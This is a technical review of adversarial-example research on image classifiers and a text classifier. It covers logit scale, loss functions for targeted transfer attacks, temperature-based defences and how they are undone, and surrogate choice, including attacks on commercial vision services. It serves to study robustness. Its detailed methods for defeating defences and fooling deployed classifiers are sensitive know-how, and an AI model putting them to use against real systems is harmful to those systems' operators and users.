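Losses on different models are hard to compare because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, so two models can give the same answer to every input and still have very different losses. The choice of loss function matters too, especially in targeted attacks, where cross-entropy almost stops changing once the surrogate predicts the target class with high confidence.

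### Same answers, different loss

Suppose a two-class model has a margin of −2 on half its inputs and +2 on the other half. The cross-entropy losses are 2.13 and 0.13, so the mean is 1.13. Multiplying every logit by 5 doesn't change which logit is largest, so the model makes the same predictions and the same adversarial examples fool it. But the margins become −10 and +10, and the mean loss rises to 5.0 while the error rate stays at 50%.

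The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and scales, with every original margin at either −2 or +2.

| Error rate | Mean loss, logits × 0.2 | Mean loss, original logits | Mean loss, logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.00005 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.13 | 5.00 |

Larger logits lower the loss on correct answers and raise it on wrong ones. A confident model with 10% errors can therefore have a higher mean loss (1.00) than an unconfident model with 50% errors (0.71). For this reason, a table of one attack's losses on several architectures could rank them in the wrong order by error rate.

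Real networks differ in the scale of their logits. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) found that the spread of the logits on 1,000 ImageNet images varied between architectures. The architecture alone also doesn't identify a model. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones.

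### Defences that only change confidence

A defence can exploit this by changing only a model's confidence, usually by dividing every logit by a temperature, *T*, before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, and one above 1 makes it less confident.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.96% at every temperature. The table shows its accuracy under TextFooler, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

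| Model and attack method | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 17.82% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident version | 54.35% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident version, calibrated before the attack | 17.82% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident version | 20.98% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident version, calibrated before the attack | 21.89% | 31.52% |
| Underconfident version, attacked at the most damaging temperature | 17.82% | 21.98% |

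The overconfident version seemed about three times as robust because its probabilities barely changed when the attack edited the text, so the search had little information to guide its edits. An attacker can get around this by calibrating a copy of the model with the temperature that gives the lowest mean loss on clean, labelled data, then building the examples on the copy and submitting them to the original. This method removed almost all of the apparent robustness.

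Calibration did not work on the underconfident version, although an exact fit should undo any change of scale. Raina and colleagues suggest that their gradient-based fitting had trouble finding a temperature between 0 and 1. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective worked.

Target-model loss would have been misleading here as well. The underconfident version assigned its chosen answer an average probability of 50.00007%, so its loss was about 0.693 whether it was right or wrong. An attack could make it misclassify every review without noticeably raising its mean loss.

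Some training methods have the same effect by accident. One form of adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.54%, but accuracy fell to 18.36% after calibration. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Training at a high temperature, by contrast, changes the model's weights and therefore its answers, and it seems to produce a real gain. A model trained with *T* = 200 had 26.83% accuracy under TextFooler after calibration, compared with 18.79% for a similar model trained at the normal temperature.

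### Two attacks on the same target

Comparing two attacks is safer when both use the same target, inputs and loss function, because their losses are then on the same scale. In a two-class problem, rescaling can change which attack has the higher mean loss, even though it cannot change which causes the higher loss on a given input.

Suppose attack A gives a margin of −6 on 30% of inputs and +2 on the rest, while attack B gives −1 on every input. B fools the model on every input and A on only 30%, but A has the higher mean loss, at 1.89 compared with 1.31 for B. If the logits were a tenth as large, both attacks would fool the model on the same inputs as before, but the mean losses would be 0.73 for A and 0.74 for B, putting B slightly ahead.

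With three or more classes, the ranking can change even on a single input. In the three-class example from Robey and colleagues, the input with the highest cross-entropy (0.97) was correctly classified, while a misclassified input had a loss of 0.92. Multiplying the logits by 5 changes these losses to 0.55 and 1.08, so a search for the highest cross-entropy would find an adversarial example.

A researcher who has saved the logits can check whether their scale affects which attack ranks first by recomputing the mean losses at several temperatures. If the same attack has the highest mean loss at all of them, the scale is not responsible for its rank.

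### One attack on two targets

Subtracting each model's clean loss does not correct for differences in logit scale. Suppose a two-class model starts with a margin of +2 on every input, and an attack moves half of them to −2. The mean loss rises by 1.0. If the logits are multiplied by 5, the same attack raises it by 5.0. Subtraction does remove most of the loss from inputs that the model already misclassified before the attack.

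Dividing a transferred attack's loss increase by that of a direct attack also fails to remove the effect of logit scale. If a transferred attack lowers a margin from 2 to 1 and a direct attack lowers it to −1, the transferred attack produces 16% of the direct attack's increase in cross-entropy. Multiplying the logits by 5 reduces this to 0.1%. The ratio would be one third at both scales if the loss were minus the margin. Scale likewise cancels out of the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues derived, because their loss is proportional to the classifier's score.

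Calibrating each model first makes their losses comparable if the models differ only in the scale of their logits. Multiplying the logits by 5 makes the best temperature five times higher, so the calibrated probabilities don't change. But real models also differ in accuracy, and calibration makes a more accurate model more confident.

Suppose two calibrated two-class models have clean error rates of 1% and 20%, and each model gives all its predictions the same confidence, which must then be 0.99 for the first and 0.80 for the second. If an attack makes each model misclassify half its inputs without changing its confidence, the mean cross-entropy losses are 2.31 and 0.92. The model that was more accurate on clean inputs has about two and a half times the loss, even though both models now have the same error rate.

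Researchers often test only images that every model classifies correctly. The temperature has no best value on those images, because with no errors the loss keeps falling as confidence rises. They need to fit the temperature on a separate, unselected sample.

Success rates are a better basis than average loss for comparing targets, because rescaling a model's logits changes its loss but not its answers. Dividing the transfer success rate on each target by that target's white-box success rate can adjust for how easy the target is to attack, but it has the drawbacks described in the first section.

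### Four loss functions

Some loss functions depend less on scale than cross-entropy does. The margin loss is minus the margin. The raw logit loss, which Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, proposed for targeted attacks, is minus the logit of the wanted class *t*. The rescaling-invariant loss in AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

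$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The table applies all four to the altered cat image from the first section. The toy target's logits were 1.4 for cat, 1.2 for dog and −0.2 for bird, and the wanted class is dog.

| Loss | Formula | Range | Effect of multiplying logits by *c* | Toy value | Toy value, logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\ln p_y$ | 0 upwards | Can rise or fall | 0.70 | 0.31 |
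| Margin loss | $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$ | Any number | Multiplied by *c* | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Raw logit loss | $-z_t$ | Any number | Multiplied by *c* | −1.2 | −6.0 |
| DLR | As above | −1 upwards | None | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The raw logit loss is the least useful for comparing models. Adding 10 to every logit lowers this loss by 10 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Its value also doesn't show whether the attack succeeded, since an attack that raises the dog logit to 1.2 succeeds if the cat logit is 1.0 but fails if it is 1.4. The loss is also unbounded, which can cause trouble when an attacker combines it with other terms. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a bounded measure of feature similarity to the attack. It found that this measure helped less with the raw logit loss, which could grow until it outweighed the new term.

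DLR removes the effect of scale but still depends on the third-highest logit. If the correct class's logit is 2 and the others are 1 and 0, DLR is −0.5. If the last logit is −8 instead, DLR is −0.1, even though the margin is still 1. A value closer to zero therefore does not always mean the model is closer to an error. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for correctly classified inputs. With at least four classes, it has no upper limit for misclassified inputs, so a few extreme values could dominate its mean too.

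Another option is a margin between probabilities instead of logits. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses the wanted class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes, and relates it to the chance of success on a randomly chosen black-box model. This margin lies between −1 and 1. Rescaling the logits can change its size but not its sign. For the toy image, multiplying the logits by 5 changes the margin from −0.09 to −0.46.

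In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models, the margin loss and DLR performed similarly on average as attack objectives. Average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 49.46% with the margin loss, less than a percentage point higher than with DLR. On individual models, however, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

Croce and Hein also tested rescaling on a CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradient was almost entirely zero. Accuracy was 78.94% under the cross-entropy attack and about 40% under the margin attack. Dividing the logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

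Cross-entropy can also be a worse guide than the margin loss for attacks that do not use gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) ran Square Attack, a random search, on a ResNet-50 for up to 15,000 steps. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss but on only 85.0% with cross-entropy. Committing early to one wrong class raised the cross-entropy rate to 98.0% and made no difference with the margin loss. This suggests that the untargeted cross-entropy attack was slowed by moving towards several wrong classes at once.

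### Saturation in targeted attacks

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy on the target class, which cannot go below zero. The table shows this loss approaching zero in a two-class problem as the target class's lead over the other class grows.

| Lead in logits | Probability of wanted class | Cross-entropy on wanted class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
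| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

Doubling the lead from 10 to 20 lowers the loss by less than 0.00005. The extra lead makes no difference on the surrogate, where the attack has already succeeded, but it might determine whether the example works on a target model with slightly different class boundaries.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the logits of 50 images during targeted attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target class's lead grew quickly for a few iterations and then levelled off. With the raw logit loss, it kept growing because the gradient with respect to the target class's logit is always −1.

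They blame the vanishing gradient, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient still produces a full step. In a two-class problem, the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin also have the same signs. One possible reason is momentum. If the attack adds up gradients from successive steps without normalising them first, large early gradients can outweigh small later ones. Another possible reason is that, with many classes, cross-entropy puts most of its weight on the strongest competing classes, so its gradient points in a different direction from that of the raw logit loss.

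### The logit calibration experiments

Weng and colleagues tried three ways to prevent saturation during the attack. The simplest shrinks the logits by dividing them by a fixed temperature. The second divides them by the current gap between the two highest logits. The gap after division is always 1, so the target class's probability cannot exceed 0.73 and the loss cannot fall below 0.31. The third replaces cross-entropy with the angle between the image's features and the target class's weights, which removes the effect of their lengths.

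The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each of four networks served in turn as the surrogate, with the other three used for testing. Every attack also used momentum, random image resizing and gradient smoothing. The table shows how often a DenseNet-121 gave the target label after 20, 100 and 300 iterations, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | ResNet-50 surrogate: 20 | 100 | 300 | VGG-16 surrogate: 20 | 100 | 300 |
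|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Raw logit | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| Cross-entropy, *T* = 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% | 3.3% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, *T* = 10 | 31.6% | 68.5% | 77.0% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, divided by gap | 33.3% | 65.8% | 76.5% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 38.9% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

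With the ResNet-50 surrogate, a temperature of 5 was 6.3 points better than ordinary cross-entropy after 20 iterations and 35.1 points better after 300, so short runs would have missed most of the difference. Zhao and colleagues had already argued that targeted transfer looked harder than it was because researchers stopped their attacks too early.

The temperature made a large difference even though it never changed the surrogate's predictions. After 300 iterations, the ResNet-50 examples succeeded 19.5% of the time with *T* = 0.5, 42.7% with *T* = 1 and 77.8% with *T* = 5. The rate then fell slowly to 72.3% at *T* = 100, almost the same as for the raw logit loss. Weng and colleagues show that the two agree because all classes have nearly equal probability at a very high temperature, so the gradient only pushes towards the target class. The better results at *T* = 5 and *T* = 10 suggest that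 pushing away from the strongest competing classes also helps.

No calibration was best everywhere. The angle method was among the best with ResNet-50 but failed with VGG-16. Dividing by the gap did well in both cases above, but not when the model gave the target class a very low probability. For the least likely class, dividing by the gap had a 23.0% success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 58.8% for *T* = 5 and 52.4% for the raw logit loss. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, no loss had a success rate above 3.3% on any target model.

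The advantage over the raw logit loss also disappeared in a test on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. With all four networks as surrogates, the raw logit loss produced the target label for 16 of 100 images, *T* = 5 for 15, and division by the gap for 12. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

### Later work on targeted transfer

Later researchers have mostly kept these losses and looked for gains elsewhere. An exception is the 2024 paper by Weng, Luo and Li, which tries to avoid choosing a separate temperature for each surrogate. Their method divides the logits by

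$$C = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{\sigma T},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits. They report higher success rates than with the earlier calibrations. Multiplying every logit by a constant leaves *C* unchanged, however, so the calibrated logits still depend on the surrogate's original scale.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *S4ST* that transforming the image during the attack matters more than the loss, and that specialised losses fail without such transformations. Their attack, which relies mainly on rescaling the image, reached an average targeted success rate of 83.0%, 14.2 points higher than the best earlier transformation method. They still used the gap-based loss from Weng and colleagues, and ran it for 900 iterations.

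In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) attacked separate blocks of the image as well as the whole image, so that a target model might detect the intended object whichever part of the image it relied on. The table gives average success rates over four targets after 200 iterations.

| Loss | ResNet-50, whole image | ResNet-50, with blocks | VGG-16, whole image | VGG-16, with blocks |
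|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 36.8% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Raw logit | 38.6% | 49.7% | 7.7% | 15.2% |
| Calibrated, from Weng and colleagues | 39.9% | 51.3% | 6.8% | 13.4% |

The blocks helped cross-entropy most but did not close the gap. With VGG-16, cross-entropy with the blocks beat the raw logit loss without them, so a poor loss is not always the main obstacle.

The raw logit and calibrated losses are close in this table and have been close in other tests. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), both averaged 10.3% when a DenseNet-121 surrogate attacked four transformers, a different family of networks. Adding a stage that attacked the surrogate's internal features raised the averages to 13.8% for the raw logit loss and 15.6% for the calibrated loss.

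In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues also found almost no difference between the raw logit loss and the calibrated loss. With the ResNet-50 surrogate excluded, the raw logit loss averaged 11.2% over 12 models, the calibrated loss 11.0%, and an attack that mixes features from unaltered images into the surrogate's internal layers 32.4%. Two other methods they put in the feature group had lower averages than both logit-based losses, so their results don't fully support their conclusion that attacks on internal features consistently beat attacks on the logits.

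## Whether a higher loss on the surrogate predicts success on the target

An attack that takes many small steps nearly always reaches a higher loss on its surrogate than an attack that takes one large step, but it can transfer less well. In early experiments, Kurakin and colleagues found that many-step attacks fooled the surrogate more often than one-step attacks but fooled other models less often, and they suggested that the two abilities might be inversely related. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the one-step attack also transferred better than its many-step version.

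The usual explanation is overfitting. An attack that runs for many steps may exploit quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share, much as a network trained for too long can memorise quirks of its training data. If this were the whole explanation, raising the surrogate's loss further could make an example less likely to transfer.

### Perturbation size and the number of steps

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, found a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. Researchers often set the step size to the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps. A one-step attack then moves every pixel by the full budget, but a many-step attack moves a pixel that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the budget is 16/255 and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255, a pixel that brightens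 in seven steps and darkens in three ends up 6.4/255 from where it started. Both attacks stay within the same ℓ∞ limit, but the one-step attack changes the image more in total.

To separate these effects, they varied the step size and the number of steps independently, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate. With the step size fixed, more steps improved transfer, and with enough steps the many-step attack beat the one-step attack. Larger steps also helped. Transfer success closely followed the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, which measures the total change to the image. The many-step attacks in earlier comparisons had transferred badly because they took too few steps.

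Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation either. The one-step attack already moves every pixel as far as the budget allows, so no other attack can make a larger ℓ2 change within the same limit. The longer attacks still overtook it, so they must have found better directions.

Transfer improved with more steps and then levelled off, and adding momentum, random resizing or gradient smoothing did not change this. *SoK* found that extra steps on this plateau can raise the loss on the surrogate without fooling more targets, so some overfitting may still occur.

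### The rank of the correct class

Once an attack fools the surrogate on every image, its success rate can't distinguish it from a stronger attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues therefore also measured the "interest class rank". For an untargeted attack, this is the position of the correct class when the classes are sorted from highest logit to lowest. A rank of 1 means the model is right, and 20 means 19 wrong classes have higher logits. With 1,000 classes, the strongest possible attack gives a rank of 1,000. For a targeted attack, the measure is the rank of the class the attacker wants, and a lower rank means a stronger attack.

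The same cross-entropy loss can correspond to very different ranks for the correct class. If a 1,000-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.0009, the loss is 7.01 however the rest is divided. The correct class ranks second if one wrong class has 0.9 and the others share the remainder evenly, but last if all 999 wrong classes share the remainder evenly. Rank also has the advantage that rescaling a model's logits does not change it.

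Cross-entropy and the margin loss mostly raise the logits of classes that are already close to winning, which is a quick way to cause an error but not to push the correct class far down the ranking. To do that, Zhang, Benz and colleagues proposed relative cross-entropy (RCE), which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all *K* possible labels:

$$\text{RCE} = \ell(x, y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(x, k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k - z_y.$$

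The logarithm in the softmax is the same for every label, so it cancels and leaves the mean logit minus the correct class's logit. For the toy cat image, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1. The table shows how quickly each loss changes as each of the image's logits rises.

| Loss | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 |
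| Relative cross-entropy | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

An attack on the margin raises only the dog logit. Cross-entropy weights dog nearly three times as heavily as bird, while relative cross-entropy weights them equally. The weights in relative cross-entropy also stay the same throughout the attack, so it does not saturate as ordinary cross-entropy can.

Relative cross-entropy is less new than it looks, because in a targeted attack it is almost identical to the raw logit loss. It equals the mean logit minus the correct class's logit, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that the logits of trained networks sum to almost exactly zero. For ResNet-50, the 1,000 logits summed to 0.01 on average, while their absolute values summed to about 1,830. The mean logit is therefore nearly constant, so relative cross-entropy depends almost entirely on the correct class's logit. The two losses performed similarly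 in targeted attacks.

### How much of the extra strength transfers

The next table compares the three losses in untargeted attacks of 20 steps. The target columns are averages over five other ImageNet models.

| Loss | Rank on surrogate | Rank on targets | Success on surrogate | Success on targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 390 | 17 | 100% | 69.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 37 | 100% | 69.8% |
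| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 76 | 100% | 71.3% |

Attacks that reached a higher rank on the surrogate also reached a higher rank on every target. This is better evidence than two curves that rise together during one attack, because all three attacks took the same number of steps. But the average rank on the targets more than quadrupled from the first row to the last, while the success rate rose by only 2.1 points. Most of the increase in rank must have come from images that the targets already misclassified.

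With momentum, resizing and gradient smoothing added, switching from cross-entropy to relative cross-entropy doubled the average rank on the targets from 194 to 388, but the success rates were nearly identical, at 95.6% and 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, relative cross-entropy gave a higher average rank on the targets than the margin loss but fooled them about one percentage point less often. Zhang, Benz and colleagues therefore have good evidence that rank transfers, but much weaker evidence that a higher rank on the surrogate causes more untargeted errors.

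The extra rank could still matter if something weakens the perturbation. With random noise added to the altered images, the average rank on the surrogate was 201 for relative cross-entropy, 71 for cross-entropy and 33 for the margin loss.

Relative cross-entropy made a much larger difference in targeted attacks. With 200 steps and the same three additions, cross-entropy produced the wanted label for 100% of images on the surrogate and an average of 24.0% on the five targets. Relative cross-entropy produced it for 98.9% on the surrogate and 48.2% on the targets. Choosing the loss by success on the surrogate would therefore have favored cross-entropy, even though it transferred about half as well.

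### The gap between the two losses

An example's loss on the target equals its loss on the surrogate plus the gap between them. For the toy cat image, the target loss is 1.01 − 0.31 = 0.70. Raising the loss on the surrogate therefore helps only if at least part of the increase carries over to the target.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derive an upper bound on the size of this gap. Let *D* be the target's loss minus the surrogate's, *x* the clean image, *x′* the altered one and δ the perturbation. For small perturbations, they show that

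$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(x')^2\big] \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla D(x)\|_2^2\big]}_{\text{difference between the models}} + \underbrace{(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla \ell_F(x')\|_2^2\big]}_{\text{slope}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|_2^2 \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial^2 \ell_F(x')}{\partial x_i^2}\Big|\Big]}_{\text{curvature}},$$

where ℓ_F is the surrogate's loss and *C* is at most 1.

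The last two terms measure how flat the surrogate's loss is around the altered image. Many attacks search for flat peaks, on the theory that the target's loss surface resembles a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's. A small shift barely lowers the loss at a flat peak but can lower it a lot at a narrow one.

The bound partly supports this idea, since a flatter peak makes the last two terms smaller. But the first term compares the models' losses and gradients on the clean image, so the attacker can reduce it only by choosing a different surrogate. If this term is large, the gap may be large even at a flat peak. Slope and curvature can also differ as measures of flatness, since the top of a narrow spike has zero slope but high curvature.

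A flat peak may also be low. Suppose one altered image has a loss of 6 on the surrogate and 2.5 on the target, while another, on a flatter peak, has losses of 2 and 1.8. The second image has a much smaller gap between its losses, but the first has the higher loss on the target.

Fan and colleagues make an error when they derive a guarantee about the target from this bound. They claim that the target's squared loss is at least the absolute difference between the surrogate's squared loss and *K*, the whole right-hand side of the bound. This is not true in general. If the loss is 3 on the surrogate and 2 on the target, the squared gap is 1. If *K* is also 1, their formula gives a lower bound of 8 on the target's squared loss, which is actually 4. The correct guarantee is that the target's root-mean-square loss is at least the surrogate's minus √*K*. This still supports their main argument, because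 the first term remains part of *K*.

They also assume that an example's loss is never higher on the target than on the surrogate. Differences in logit scale can break this assumption. Flatness still seems useful in practice. Fan and colleagues designed an attack to optimise an approximation of the bound and report an average success rate of 90% against transformers.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

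Surrogates trained against very small perturbations often produce more transferable examples than ordinary surrogates do, but surrogates trained against large perturbations can do worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain this as a trade-off between two properties of the surrogate.

A surrogate is smooth if its gradient changes little as the image moves. Smoothness is measured by the largest curvature of the loss around clean images, with lower curvature meaning a smoother model. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. Similarity on the clean image means that the attack starts in a direction that also works on the target. Smoothness makes that direction more likely to stay useful as the image moves further away.

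Adversarial training made the surrogates smoother but made their gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. Most of the smoothing came at small training budgets, while similarity kept falling as the budget grew. This fits the way transfer success first rose and then fell.

To test the explanation more widely, they trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The training methods included adversarial training, data augmentation and several penalties on large gradients. For each of 24 combinations of target and attack budget, they calculated how four properties correlated with transfer success across the surrogates.

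| Property | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| Surrogate's accuracy on clean images | −0.26 to 0.29 |
| Attack's success on the surrogate | −0.16 to 0.20 |
| Surrogate's smoothness | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.59 to 0.92 |

Smoothness and similarity together explained 69–92% of the variation in transfer success. Adding the other two properties raised this by at most five percentage points.

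The low correlations for success on the surrogate are partly due to the study's design. Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately used accurate surrogates and a strong attack, so success was probably high on nearly all the surrogates and varied too little to explain much. They also measured success on the surrogate, not loss. Their result does show that once an attack reliably fools every surrogate, its success on them is a poor guide to which surrogate to use.

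Neither a surrogate's smoothness nor its similarity to the target is enough alone for attacks to transfer well. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give some probability to wrong classes, made the CIFAR-10 surrogates smoother but much less similar to the targets. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the success rate on a ResNet-50 target fell from 79.9% with an ordinary surrogate to about 50%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for model weights around which the training loss is flat, raised the success rate to 97.5%. It did slightly better than directly penalising large input gradients, although the penalties made the surrogates smoother. On ImageNette, the penalties usually did better. The best surrogates on both datasets generally came from combining sharpness-aware minimisation with a gradient penalty.

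### Surrogates that stop training early

Training a surrogate for less time can also improve transfer. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained models for 90 epochs and built adversarial examples on checkpoints saved during training. They compared each architecture's best early checkpoint with the one with the lowest validation loss.

On CIFAR-10, a many-step attack with momentum reduced the accuracy of five targets to 16–27% when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet-18, and to 2–6% when it was the best early version of that model. On ImageNet, replacing a fully trained DenseNet-121 surrogate with an early version reduced a ResNet-18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%. Early stopping made little difference with a MobileNetV2 surrogate and did not help with surrogates that were robust to many-step attacks.

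These comparisons make early stopping look somewhat better than it is, because Miller and Vosoughi chose the best early version using its results on the targets. The bias is probably small, since the same version worked best on different targets for all but one of the attacks.

Their explanation resembles the one from Zhang, Hu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's similarity to the targets rose sharply after the 30th pass, when the learning rate dropped, and transfer improved too. In many cases similarity then stayed high while transfer got worse, so similarity could not be the only cause. The surrogate's loss surface was less curved at the best early version than at the end of training. A regression on similarity and curvature, with a separate constant for each surrogate architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy after the attack.

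Miller and Vosoughi found that an undertrained surrogate with a different architecture from the target could produce stronger transferred attacks than a fully trained surrogate with the same architecture, which many researchers had assumed would produce the strongest. A defence that withstands examples from the fully trained surrogate in testing may therefore still be vulnerable to other transferred attacks.

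### Defended surrogates and defended targets

The best surrogate also depends on how the target was trained. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them defended against adversarial examples. The table gives the targets' average error rates over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate in each case was the one with median robustness.

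| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 26.8% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 32.6% |

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. With AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, examples from undefended surrogates raised the defended targets' error rate by 1.6 points, compared with 12.8 points for examples from the defended surrogate.

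Surrogate-model loss would probably have been a misleading guide to success on the target here. Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack can reach, so an attack should reach a higher loss on an undefended surrogate. Choosing the surrogate with the highest loss would then favor an undefended model, which would be a poor choice for a defended target.

Most earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates. To estimate how much this understated the threat, Fenaux and colleagues compared the best attack from undefended surrogates with the best attack when the attacker could also use defended ones. On CIFAR-10, the defended targets' error rates were 16.89% and 29.47%, a difference of 12.58 points. On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was half as large, the difference against defended targets was 4.40 points. Fenaux and colleagues report 4.22 points because they let the defender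 sometimes use an undefended model, so that the attacker can't be sure which kind it faces.

A surrogate's robustness poorly predicted how well its adversarial examples transferred to other defended models. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, ranging from some of the least robust to some of the most robust. For each attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but a moderate relationship would be hard to detect with only ten surrogates.

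### Predicting individual examples

A relationship that holds on average may still be too weak to predict whether a particular example will fool a particular target. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested this under conditions that should have made prediction easy. They trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, then used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. They used each surrogate to build 100 examples from each of 100 images, with matching attack settings.

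For untargeted transfer, the two surrogates' matching examples had the same outcome on a target 80% of the time, but in many of these cases both examples failed. When Katzir and Elovici excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. For targeted transfer, it fell from 82% to 14%. They conclude that an attacker without access to the target's parameters has practically no way to predict whether a given example will work.

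This conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, the lower figures leave out examples that fail on both models, even though correctly predicting a failure is also useful. Second, the attack produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where small differences between models can change the outcome. Few examples went far past the boundary, so the experiment cannot show whether a higher loss on the surrogate would have made transfer more predictable.

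Their other results show that some of the variation is predictable. With one surrogate and 100 targets on CIFAR-10, they calculated the share of targets each example fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.45 over all examples but averaged only 0.19 among examples built from the same image. On MNIST, the figures were 0.18 and 0.02. The choice of image therefore mattered more than the choice of perturbation, so an average over many images does not show which ones are fragile.

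Results on one kind of target may not carry over to another. Katzir and Elovici's MNIST examples, built on a convolutional network, fooled similar networks 8% of the time on average but random forests 74% of the time. The correlation between an example's success rates on the two kinds of target was only 0.24.

### Confidence and commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) studied transfer to four commercial image-recognition services without knowing their architectures or training data. They tested 180 combinations of surrogate settings and attacks, using 200 original images for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification.

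Earlier laboratory studies had found that adversarial examples transferred better when the gap between the surrogate's logits for its chosen wrong class and the next class was larger. On the commercial services, a larger logit gap often made no difference, and the gap between the two classes' probabilities predicted transfer better. This may be because the probability gap, like cross-entropy in a targeted attack, barely changes once the surrogate is confident. If transfer also stops improving at that point, the probability gap would track transfer more closely than the logit gap.

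One-step attacks also transferred better than many-step attacks in this study. In object recognition, the one-step attack's misclassification rate was about seven percentage points higher than that of its many-step version. Overfitting could explain this difference, but so could the size of the perturbations. Mao and colleagues also found that transfer was much more strongly related to a perturbation's ℓ2 norm than to its ℓ∞ norm, so the one-step attack may have done better because it changed the images more, as in the earlier comparisons that Zhang, Benz and colleagues re-examined.

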